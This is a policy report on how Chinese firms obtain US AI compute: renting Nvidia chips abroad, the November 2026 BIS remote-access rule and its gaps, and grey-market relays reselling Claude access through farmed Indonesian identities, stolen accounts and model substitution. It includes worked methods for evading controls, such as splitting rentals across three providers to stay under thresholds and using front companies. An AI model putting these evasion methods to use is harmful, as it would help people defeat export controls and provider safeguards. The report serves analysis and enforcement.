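In the best-documented case, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation from autumn 2025 summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal covered 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which hold 72 chips each, and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

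Telepolis also repeats claims that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in leased data centres in Southeast Asia, but it does not give the size of the leases. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using chips in East Asian data centres.

Some of the rented chips were in the United States. *Безоблачно*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites 2024 reports that ByteDance had rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle.

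Trade figures suggest that rentals were common but do not show how common. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its rules on China. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent in the same period. But a billing address does not show where a chip went, and smuggling or local demand could also help explain both findings.

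### What US law permitted in late 2026

BIS's old view, dating from 2009, was that rental fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included an entity that only rented the chips.

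The rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), addresses rental directly. It applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, such companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP".

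Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the threshold. INF Tech's 32 systems come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

A data-centre operator that bought chips lawfully in 2025 will need a licence to begin a large rental to a Chinese company in 2027. The chips do not move, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer.

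A separate test is based on the customer's share of the data centre's computing power. BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered chips exported for a Chinese company that is their exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50 percent of that power. In *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026), Steptoe thinks this may put bare-metal rentals to Chinese customers in doubt.

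The table applies both tests to new rentals of H100s. It assumes that each data centre has no other Chinese customers.

| Arrangement | Position after November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 500 of 5,000 chips in Malaysia | Permitted without a licence for remote access (7.9 million TPP) |
| It rents 1,000 of the 5,000 | Licence required (15.8 million TPP) |
| It rents the 1,000 through a Singapore reseller | Licence required if the supplier or operator knows |
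| It rents 400 of 600 chips in a small data centre | Below the threshold, but BIS requires a licence because the share is 67 percent |
| It rents 1,000 of the 5,000 only to recommend products to shoppers | Exempt from the new threshold if the exporter reports the arrangement |
| It rents 1,000 chips in Texas | Outside the text of the rule |

The last row is surprising for a rule meant to limit Chinese access to American technology. National Law Review explains that a chip installed in the United States has not been exported, so the rule does not cover it. A rental like ByteDance's from Oracle would therefore not need a licence under this rule, but the same rental in Malaysia would.

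Nvidia has also set its own limit. It has told customers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A customer can meet that limit and still violate the new BIS threshold. For example, the owner of 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, but would exceed the BIS threshold by a factor of more than six.

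### Lawful gap or old violation?

Whether INF Tech's lease broke the law depends partly on the interpretation of the 2023 rule. BIS had long advised that renting was outside the export rules, and on that view the Indonesian operator and its customer used a lawful gap. BIS's current reading suggests that whoever exported the chips should have had a licence if INF Tech was the main user of the data centre. The operator had INF Tech lined up as a customer before it bought the chips, which makes it easier to argue that they were "for" INF Tech.

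BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, according to WilmerHale, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre deals contestable. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the older licence requirement still applied to chips for companies with Chinese headquarters, Miller & Chevalier reports. But BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators whose business otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). An operator could reasonably have taken these statements to mean that renting was still allowed.

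Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies also have a grace period, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that applying by then is not enough, and that the rule does not define "significant". So in late November 2026 some large rentals were still running under this grace period, although BIS already considered those that broke the 50 percent test unlawful.

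### Looking past the direct customer

In the Hangzhou example, the rule still covers the rental even though a Singapore company's name is on the contract. The limit also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training or provides such a company with models. So if an AI developer rents servers abroad and sells a Chinese company access to its model, the data centre may need a licence even though the Chinese company never rents a chip.

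A supplier also has to find out how the data centre screens its tenants, including who owns or controls them. A data centre that cannot or will not provide this information raises a red flag. This red flag has unusual legal force because BIS presumes that a supplier who ships without resolving it knows of a forbidden use. Suppliers can therefore no longer protect themselves by not asking.

The presumption works less well when a reseller lies convincingly. If the Singapore reseller names a front company with genuine papers, the cloud firm can pass that name to the data-centre owner, who passes it to the supplier. Everyone above the reseller may have done the required checks. They may also have had no contractual right to ask for more, which is why Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects many leases to need new terms.

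### The Remote Access Security Act and licence conditions

BIS may not have the power to enforce all of this. According to WilmerHale, it had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to extend its authority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS control remote access, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The power would cover foreign persons' remote use of controlled technology when that use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

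The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by November 17. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were also considering a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips, as part of the annual defence bill.

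Without a new law, BIS's position is probably strongest when somebody ships new chips to a data centre, because BIS plainly has power over exports. Its position is weaker when the chips are already there and only the customer changes. An operator fined in that situation could cite BIS's own advice from 2009 and 2014.

BIS can avoid part of this problem by attaching conditions to a licence, as its January 2026 policy on H200s and weaker chips does. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the conditions add to the screening duties described earlier by placing restrictions on renting the chips to remote users headquartered in any of eight places, including China, or to organisations on the Entity List.

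These conditions have hardly been tested in practice. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

### Identity checks by compute providers

The November rule makes chip suppliers find out what data centres know about their tenants. An earlier paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed putting the main duty on the firms that rent out the computing power, an idea taken from banking. Providers would verify the identity of customers who exceed a set level of use, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that the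 scheme covered the most powerful models without burdening ordinary customers. Egan and Heim argued that this could be more precise than a chip ban, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader customer-identification rule. American cloud firms would have to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The firms would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind that reporting requirement in January 2025, and the department had issued no final rule by mid-2025. The November 2026 rule amends only the export regulations, so it does not put the proposal into effect.

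The 2024 proposal would have required Oracle to identify ByteDance as the customer for chips in the United States. It would not have applied to an Indonesian operator that owned its chips and did not resell an American cloud service. The November rule covers the Indonesian operator but not the data centre in the United States.

They also differ in what the government learns. Under the November rule, suppliers keep records of the data centre's customer checks and must be able to show them to BIS, but they do not have to send BIS a regular list of every tenant. BIS therefore has no easy way to add up what one customer rents from several providers.

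### One job in three accounts

Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory now wants 2,100 H100s. At one data centre they would come to 33 million TPP, far above the threshold. The laboratory can instead rent 700 chips, under its own name, from each of three unrelated companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. Each rental comes to 11.1 million TPP. If the data centres are not linked, have no other Chinese customers and give the laboratory less than half of their capacity, the text of the rule does not seem to require a licence for any of the rentals.

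Splitting the training of a single model between countries slows it somewhat, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between countries are much slower than cables inside a building. Separate experiments, or answers to users' questions, are easier to divide.

A laboratory that can wait may not need to split the job at all, because the threshold depends on the number of chips, not on how long the customer uses them. A job that needs 2 million H100-hours would take about 40 days on 2,100 chips. On 700 chips, it would take about four months and stay below the limit.

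If each provider gave BIS the name of the customer's ultimate parent, the number of chips and the dates, BIS could detect the split by adding the three rentals together. It would then need a limit on each customer's total across all providers, which the current threshold does not set. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether even a single provider must combine the use of separate Chinese customers.

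Front companies would make the total harder to find. If the laboratory used three, BIS would see three small, apparently unrelated customers. Providers would have to compare payment accounts, login addresses, and job start and stop times. None of these would prove much alone, because an honest contractor might also pay for several clients. But someone who uses a front to conceal a fact from BIS or to give a supplier false papers risks violating the rules on false information and evasion, even if each rental is small.

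A lower threshold would force the laboratory to use more fronts. If checks began above 100 chips, it would need at least 21 accounts to avoid them. Suppose each account also faced a lighter check that catches a false customer 10 percent of the time. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one account being caught would be 27 percent with three accounts and 89 percent with 21. Catching one account would still achieve little unless the provider warned the other providers, because the laboratory could replace it. The lower threshold would also make providers check many more honest customers.

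### Objections from customers and cloud firms

Customers may not want their chip supplier to know what they are working on, especially if it also sells to their competitors. A provider can check who owns a customer and how much capacity it rents without reading its programs or data, and it could send customers' names to a government agency or an independent auditor instead of the chip supplier. The size and timing of a rental can still reveal when a company is training a new model, and detecting split jobs would require even more detailed records.

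As with chip orders, checking a customer costs little compared with a large rental. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 758 H100s costs about $1.1 million a month. If a thorough check of who owns the customer cost $10,000, it would add less than 0.1 percent to the first year's bill. Requiring checks only for rentals above a set size would spare small customers. Continuous monitoring would cost more than a single check, particularly when customers have customers of their own.

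Cloud firms also fear that customers will go to competitors that ask fewer questions. The November rule limits this risk because it applies to controlled chips in any foreign data centre, whatever the owner's nationality. BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. A provider outside the United States would therefore need chips that the rule does not cover. Chinese chips are an alternative, but according to Telepolis they are slower than Nvidia's and use more power. The cloud firms' objection will become stronger if that gap narrows. For now, the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, which gives Chinese customers a reason to rent there.

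### How much a cut-off costs

A provider can end a rental in minutes, while a government must find a smuggled chip before it can recover it. The provider can also record who logged in, when and from where. Morrison Foerster recommend keeping these records because investigators may need them later. But unless the provider shares them, an outsider has less evidence than in a smuggling case, which may leave false customs forms or an empty data centre.

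Cutting off access also costs the user less than seizing chips. A renter of 758 H100s who pays monthly at the invented price would lose at most about $1.1 million in prepaid rent. A smuggler who owned the same number could lose $21 million of hardware, based on the value of roughly $28,000 a chip in the Hao Global case.

Enforcement also depends on how early the provider discovers the laboratory. A laboratory discovered on day 100 of a four-month training run can continue elsewhere from its last saved copy, and one discovered after the run already has the model.

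## How resellers of model access do business

A relay that loses an account only needs to get another, and some people make their living by supplying them. This is easier than replacing a lost cloud lease, which requires a laboratory to find another provider with hundreds of available chips.

### Where the information comes from

Most of what outsiders know about this trade comes from four investigations published in 2026. Qian published one in May, based on informal conversations and desk research, including what Chinese developers write publicly about prices. Lenhard wrote another for Vectoral in July, relying mainly on one thread on a Chinese-language forum, though he also tracks visits to relays' websites. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of roughly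 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

The fourth is *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, which WIRED published in June. Its reporters talked to academics and to engineers at several technology companies in China. An investigator at Chongluadao, a Vietnamese anti-scam group, also gave them details of Telegram channels. Chongluadao later retold the article in *How users in China are constantly circumventing Anthropic's geographical restrictions* (2026).

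These accounts are less independent than they look. WIRED quotes Qian. Schmalbach's *How China’s Shadow AI API Market Works* and IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* both rely on her study, so their agreement with her about discounts adds little evidence. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a claim that China has tens of thousands of resellers, which it took from a South Korean newspaper that was apparently summarising The Information.

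Qian and Lenhard rely mostly on buyers and sellers of access for information about costs and profits, and these sources may boast or repeat rumours. The evidence on account suppliers is firmer, because Cheng interviewed Indonesians who had done the work and matched sellers' photos to places in Java and Sumatra.

### Who does what

Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Most participants own one or two links and never meet the people at the other end.

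| Participant | What they provide | What they can do if one relay closes |
|---|---|---|
| Account merchants | Accounts, singly or in batches | Sell to other relays or to individuals |
| Payment agents | Foreign payment for people in China | Serve other customers |
| Relay operators | A connection to the model, paid for in yuan | Reopen under a new name |
| Small resellers | Relay access repackaged for individuals | Buy wholesale from another relay |
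| Customers | Money, and the contents of their requests | Change two settings in their software |

The account merchants have their own suppliers. Azwa, an Indonesian student, told Cheng that she had invited about 20 people to open accounts. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), of which she kept 20,000 and the recruit got 30,000. She didn't know the name of the business behind the work or where its team was based, so police who questioned her would learn almost nothing about the relay at the other end of the supply chain.

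A crypto influencer called Maoli works further up the supply chain. He was already arranging identity checks for people who wanted to use crypto exchanges, and he mostly used the same overseas workers for Claude orders. Individuals bring him one or two orders, while relay operators bring batches and negotiate a lower rate. Shouyi and Denise (2026) report in *AI "Transfer Station" earns a million a month?* that other people from the crypto business, who used to collect free coins from promotions, have become relay merchants themselves. Claude is one of several products for suppliers like Maoli, so closing every Claude relay would cost them some income but wouldn't put them out of business.

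Specialising makes sense because recruiting villagers in Sumatra and keeping a server running take different skills. An operator who needs 50 accounts can buy a batch more easily than he can send somebody to Indonesia. He doesn't have to write the forwarding software either, because most relays use free programs that also have lawful uses.

This division of labour also explains why closing one relay has so little effect. The customer receives only a server address, a key and a list of model names, according to Schmalbach, and can get the same from a competitor in minutes. He may lose any remaining credit. The closed relay's suppliers still have their accounts to sell.

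A merchant who supplied twenty relays would be a better enforcement target than a single relay, but nobody has published who supplies whom. Cheng cites a count by the Indonesian publication Siberaman, which on November 8 found 28 listings from 16 sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. This count doesn't establish how many suppliers enforcers would have to pursue, because several sellers could depend on the same recruiters, and brokers who deal privately would not appear in public listings.

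### What a discount of 85 percent means

Relays commonly charge 1 yuan for tokens that would cost $1 at the official price. The conversions in Cheng's report imply an exchange rate of about 6.6 yuan to the dollar in November 2026, so the customer pays about 15 cents, a discount of 85 percent. A programmer who uses $200 worth of tokens in a month pays 200 yuan, or about $30. Qian gives a range of 70 to 90 percent below the official price, which means customers pay from about 2 yuan down to 0.66 yuan for $1 worth of tokens.

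Some offers are even cheaper. Lenhard found $3,333 worth of Claude use on sale for 425 yuan. That is about 2 US cents per dollar of use, or 98 percent off. Lenhard gives the price as roughly $0.13, but that figure is in yuan.

Smuggled chips, by contrast, sell for more than Nvidia charges. In the two brokers' deals described earlier, the prices were 28 and 106 percent higher. The smuggler has to buy every chip and can sell it only once. A relay operator may have paid little or nothing for his accounts and can sell one account's capacity to many people, while Anthropic bears the cost of the computing.

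The price of whole accounts supports this explanation. On November 30 one online shop charged $180 a month for a Claude Max account, plus a one-time $20 fee for identity verification. The researcher who never got into his account had paid about $190. Qian puts the official price of a Max plan at $200. So a customer who wants an account mostly to himself saves very little, and he gets a large discount only by buying tokens through a relay.

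### Where the cheap tokens come from

Qian's sources call the business "one fish, three meals". The operator earns a margin on access, gives customers less than they paid for, and perhaps sells records of their activity. Seven explanations for the low price fall under these three practices, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Explanation | Who bears the cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
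| Free credits and trials | Model providers, software start-ups | Documented by a victim and a security company; share of supply unknown |
| Shared flat-rate subscriptions | Model providers | Widely described by developers; consistent with account prices |
| Business and education discounts | Model providers | Described by an industry source and in press reports |
| Stolen cards and accounts | Cardholders, account owners, banks, providers | Open offers documented; share of supply unknown |
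| Model substitution | Customers | Measured by researchers |
| Inflated token counts | Customers | Partly a side effect of how relays work; deliberate padding only suspected |
| Sale of customers' logs | Customers | Asserted by developers; unverified |

Resellers' use of free credits is easy to document because the companies that give the credits away notice the loss. Willison (2026) relays an account from Claire Vo, who runs ChatPRD, an AI tool for product managers. She says groups repeatedly used her free trials and promotional codes, and many of them resold the tokens. One group was apparently running a studio that makes maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, which draws on the security company Okta's own observation of underground forums, also describes sellers who exploit trial offers.

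Credits don't cover the cost of every kind of account, though. Anthropic's $5 credit sells for 5 yuan (76 cents) at the usual relay rate, about a quarter of what one of Azwa's jobs cost. Farming credits is profitable only when an account costs almost nothing to open, so operators who buy accounts with a real person behind them probably want them for subscriptions.

A subscription has a flat price, and the usage it allows would cost far more if bought by the token. Suppose a $200 plan allows $2,000 of usage a month (an invented figure). An operator who sells all of it at 1 yuan per dollar of usage takes in about $303 and makes a $103 profit. He must sell $1,320 of usage to recover the $200, which takes 20 days if customers use the plan evenly. If Anthropic closes the account after ten days, he loses about $99. On these figures, shared subscriptions could explain an 85 percent discount only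 if accounts stay open for most of the paid month.

Discounts for large buyers probably explain less of the low prices. Schmalbach points out that volume pricing and other ordinary causes account for small discounts but not very large ones, which need another source of supply. An AI practitioner told Tech Planet that companies such as Google and OpenAI sell wholesale to authorised local firms, which supply smaller resellers at a mark-up but still below the retail price. DT Next reports that some resellers use shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division. Such contracts would give a relay a steadier supply than a pool of personal accounts.

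Some of the access that resellers sell is stolen. Okta found sellers openly advertising stolen login sessions together with software that checks whether they still work. Lenhard also describes customers who use a service and then reverse the card payment, and relays that pass their traffic through other companies' poorly protected support chatbots. Nobody knows how much of the supply comes from theft. IBTimes UK looked at a long forum discussion in which participants accused relays of using stolen payment details, and noted that none of them offered evidence of how common this was.

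### Getting less than the price suggests

The simplest way for an operator to cut costs at the customer's expense is to substitute a cheaper model, and audits have confirmed that this happens. Inflated token counts are less obvious. A coding assistant resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new request. The provider normally keeps a temporary copy of this text, called a cache, and charges very little to process it again. When a relay moves the customer to a different account, the customer loses the cache and pays the full rate for the same text.

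Losing the benefit of caching can cancel most of the discount. For example, a working session might cost $100 without a cache. If 90 percent of the text is repeated and cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate, a direct customer pays $10 for the new text and $9 for the rest, or $19. A relay customer who gets no benefit from the cache pays 100 yuan, about $15, for $100 worth of tokens, so he saves about 20 percent rather than the apparent 85 percent. Some operators may also add tokens on purpose, but Qian thinks outsiders can't easily tell this from lost caching.

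Logs are the most disputed source of income. A relay can store every request and answer. When a programmer uses a coding assistant, these include source code, failed attempts, test results and the version that worked, which would make good training material for another model. Several Chinese developers have said that relays sell cheap tokens to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. Qian also notes that datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with no clear origin. But she found no proof that relay operators systematically collect and sell logs, nor any evidence of who would buy them. The datasets could have come from anyone with an account.

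Qian thinks prices of 5 or 10 percent of the official rate are hard to reach without selling logs. Lenhard's package offered $3,333 worth of tokens for $64. If the operator got them from shared subscriptions at the invented cost of 10 cents per dollar of use, supplying them all would cost him $333, which is $269 more than he charged. Log sales could cover that loss. He could also avoid it by using stolen accounts or a cheaper model, or if customers never used up what they bought.

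Past prices are another reason for doubt. According to the blogger gogoduck912, resellers already charged 1 yuan per dollar in the months after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, when they sold stolen or mass-registered OpenAI accounts. Detailed logs from coding assistants hardly existed then. If he is right, relays can sustain an 85 percent discount without income from logs, though not necessarily a 98 percent discount.

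### How customers choose a seller

Public lists rank relays by current price and by uptime, the share of time that they work. Marketplaces such as Taobao show buyers' ratings. Lenhard found comparison sites and affiliate programmes, which reward people for bringing in customers, and was surprised at how mature the market was. But a relay operator ran at least one of the comparison sites, and affiliates have a reason to recommend bad relays because they earn a commission.

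These lists do some of what the private judges at the Champagne fairs did, but they don't settle disputes. A ranking mostly shows whether a server is responding and what it charges, and a relay with a bad record can return under another name.

One directory holds a daily lottery for API keys. It publishes the full list of entries before the draw, with a cryptographic method that lets anyone check that the draw was fair. The method can't confirm which model a key leads to, which matters more to the winner than the fairness of the draw.

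Forums and Telegram groups let customers warn one another about dishonest sellers, much as Greif thought the Maghribi traders warned one another about cheats. But members of a Telegram group are mostly strangers, some may be sellers posing as customers, and a seller known to cheat can probably still find buyers by cutting his price.

Refunds depend on the seller's goodwill or fear of bad publicity. The reseller who took $190 for the unusable account offered a refund after the buyer complained on X, but the buyer was still waiting for the money when Cheng wrote. Another seller warned that a Claude account might be banned immediately after passing an identity check and that he would give no refund.

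Customers are safest when they pay little in advance. An operator who disappears gains at most $3,800 if 500 customers each hold 50 yuan of credit, but about $32,000 if each has bought the 425-yuan package and used none of it. Large packages are riskier than they look, particularly from a relay that suddenly starts offering them.

Testing sites come closest to an independent check on quality. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports 625 tests of 171 relay connections over 14 days. The company publishes its data and detection software, so others can repeat the tests without trusting it. A relay operator who recognised the test questions could still send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

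Relay customers have trouble noticing when an operator substitutes a weaker model, and they can't see whether someone has copied their logs. Rankings based on price and uptime therefore favour operators who save money on what customers can't see.

### Buyers and their reasons

Programmers are the most visible customers. WIRED's interviewees in China preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code, and Qian told the magazine that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones. Demand grew early in 2026 as OpenClaw, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, became popular. Such agents use many times more tokens than a conversation does, so developers began to care about price as well as access. According to Chongluadao, this is why relays became a daily necessity for some of them.

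For other customers the discount hardly matters. Liu Xiaopai, the entrepreneur who lost nearly 20 accounts, told Cheng that he needs six or seven Max accounts for his work. An OpenAI model used to fail to solve about five of his problems a week, compared with one for Claude. Seven accounts at $200 each cost $1,400 a month, and he says that a programmer paid $7,500 couldn't solve some of the problems. He would presumably pay the full price if Anthropic let him.

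Larger organisations also buy access. The Information reported in April 2026 that big technology firms and start-ups in China were using Claude despite the restrictions, and Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) described companies that kept their access through foreign subsidiaries. Reuters found that a state-backed centre for chip-design software had recorded in a public 2024 tender document that it spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas Amazon cloud account to use Claude 3. The public disclosure suggests that the centre wasn't very worried about the consequences.

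AI laboratories may also use relays. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Qian accepts that laboratories may use relays for distillation but disputes that relays exist for that reason, which is compatible with Anthropic's allegation. Anthropic also reported that relays had mixed suspected distillation with the requests of unrelated customers, so the more ordinary customers a relay has, the harder the laboratories are to spot.

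Nobody has a good count of customers. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million website visits a month, but one person may visit every day, and a program can use a relay without opening its website. Qian and WIRED both point to Singapore's high use of Claude per person as a possible sign of Chinese customers. It may be, but Singapore is also a rich city with many regional offices, so the figure would be high anyway.

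### Who gets hurt

Customers risk exposing their data as well as losing their prepayments. A company that connects its coding assistant to a relay may be sending its source code to an operator it could never sue. Qian reports warnings about fraud and even blackmail based on leaked requests. To avoid these dangers, some Chinese developers have built relays for their own use and published the instructions.

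Other victims never chose to take part. The owner of a stolen card may have to dispute the charges with the bank, and a start-up like ChatPRD pays its model provider for tokens that someone else sells.

The Indonesians who register accounts do so willingly, but they seldom know much about what they are agreeing to. One 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah (about $1), which she said was 3 percent of her monthly income, for opening an account and buying a subscription. She never learned who would use it. If the user breaks the law, the name on file may be hers. Qian warns that recruiters could also reuse people's documents and faces to open bank accounts or make deepfakes. Neither Qian nor Cheng documents this happening to anyone recruited for Claude, but people who have sold their identity details can't easily take them back, and the same networks have been supplying crypto exchanges for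 years.

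## Network scans and quality audits of relays

Customers of relays can say what they paid, but few could count the sellers or tell which model answered their requests. Researchers have tried to count the sellers by searching the internet for relay servers, and to identify the models by buying access and testing it.

### Counting relays

Team Cymru, an American security firm that studies internet traffic, published the results of a search for relays in September 2026. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000, according to Help Net Security.

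A network scan typically contacts huge numbers of internet addresses and examines the replies, because relay software can often be identified by its login page or the format of its answers. The scan produces a count of servers, so an operator with ten servers may be counted ten times, and a programmer's private relay counts as much as a business with 5,000 customers. Some of the servers may have no connection to China or to resale. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies commonly run this kind of gateway to store answers and save tokens, and that criminals use relays to hide activity on hacked AI accounts.

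Traffic records link the relays to China. Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 servers and found that they passed traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. It also examined a cluster of relays at a few American hosting companies and found that more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to 304 of them. This is good evidence that people in barred regions use relays on a considerable scale. But 304 is less than 3 percent of even the first 10,867 relays, so the claim that all 80,000 serve users in China goes beyond the published traffic data.

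Team Cymru's count could have risen from 10,867 to more than 80,000 without a sevenfold increase in the number of relays. It could have found more of them by scanning for longer, trying more addresses or learning to recognise more versions of the software. A running total may also count a relay again each time it changes address. If 10,000 relays each changed address seven times, the list would reach 80,000 with no new relays.

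Comparing two scans would give a better estimate of the total number of relays. Suppose each finds 10,000 relays and 2,000 appear in both. The second scan found a fifth of the relays in the first, so if it is equally likely to find any relay, its 10,000 are about a fifth of the total, which would be about 50,000. An overlap of 8,000 would imply only 12,500. The estimate would be wrong if many relays move between the scans or if some are much easier to find than others. Still, repeating the same scan every month would help show whether account bans reduce the number of relays, which Team Cymru's two totals can't show.

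### What traffic volume can show

Over eight days in late August, the 4,000 addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes to the 304 relays and downloaded more than 7. At roughly four bytes per token, each address uploaded about 110 million tokens a day on average. One busy coding agent could upload that much in a day if it resent a 100,000-token conversation with each of about 1,100 requests. A whole office may also share one address, so the volume isn't clear evidence of industrial use.

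Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. On the same assumptions, the uploads amount to about 200,000 requests, and the average answer is 7 kilobytes, or a page or two of code with its formatting. Ordinary programming would produce this pattern.

A laboratory that distils a model mainly wants the answers. If it sent 200-token questions and collected 2,000-token answers, it would download more than it uploaded, so the 58 to 1 ratio counts against this simple form of distillation. But a laboratory could collect whole coding sessions instead, and its traffic would then look like a programmer's. Team Cymru could not confirm distillation because it could not read the prompts or answers, although Cimpanu reports that some clusters looked like distillation. Anthropic can better investigate this because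 it can check whether many accounts are sending variations of the same questions.

### Many hosts, one developer

The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11 percent of them. If the largest host expelled all its relays, roughly 1,200 would go offline, but their operators could rent servers elsewhere. A campaign to remove relays through hosting companies would therefore need a great many companies to cooperate.

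The software is far less varied. Of the first 10,867 relays, more than 99 percent ran one of two programs, with 9,456 running sub2api and 1,353 running its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. A developer who goes by Wei-Shaw publishes both on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

This figure probably exaggerates how much the trade depends on one developer. A scan for the marks of particular programs will mostly find those programs. An earlier study of 17 relays, by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, found that 11 ran on systems such as OneAPI and NewAPI, neither of which appears in the scan's reported results. The market may have moved to sub2api since then because it can turn flat-rate subscriptions into API access and bill each customer separately, or Team Cymru may have been looking for Wei-Shaw's programs.

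GitHub could remove sub2api, but users have already made more than 8,000 copies of the project on the site. Its project page is also available elsewhere, for instance in an index kept by Ecosyste.ms. Operators could switch to another program such as CLIProxyAPI, which also turns subscriptions into API access and has more followers on GitHub than sub2api, according to a list of such software by the security company SOCRadar. Removal would also affect people who use the software lawfully, such as a company that wants one gateway for its own staff.

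Relays that already run sub2api would keep working after the code was removed. They might stop working later if Anthropic changed its login system or checks and nobody updated the program. If a provider can control these relays through the software at all, stopping updates would therefore matter more than removing the code. The provider would have to make it hard for Wei-Shaw, or anyone who took over, to keep releasing new versions.

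The project's money may be easier to reach. Its page lists 26 commercial sponsors:

- 15 sell model access through relays.
- 7 sell residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary household connections.
- 2 sell accounts for AI services.
- 1 runs a delivery network for relay traffic.
- 1 resells image and video generation.

The page invites new sponsors to write to an address at PinCC, which it calls the official relay service built on sub2api. This suggests close ties between the project and at least one relay business. Such a business has customers and takes payments, so it is easier to investigate than an anonymous programmer, although it may still be outside the reach of an American court.

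Relays' reliance on the same few programs also helps with detection. If thousands of relays run the same program, their requests may share small patterns that a provider can learn to recognise, whatever address they come from. A case outside the AI trade shows why this is useful. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes LapDogs, a network of hacked routers and rented servers that Chinese state hackers use to hide where their attacks come from. Security firms have exposed it twice, but its operators were running new servers within a month of the old ones shutting down. Two researchers at Dakota State University found them again because a file on one new server had the same name as a file on an old one. They concluded that blocking addresses is not enough, since attackers treat addresses as temporary.

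Team Cymru has given the addresses of the relays it found to the AI companies concerned. Blocking those addresses would help only until the operators moved to new ones. It may not stop relays that send their requests through residential proxies even before then, because the provider sees a household's address instead of the relay's. Recognising the relay software by its behaviour might work for longer, but Wei-Shaw can change that behaviour once providers start to act on it, and thousands of operators can then install the new version.

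### Seventeen services, three tested

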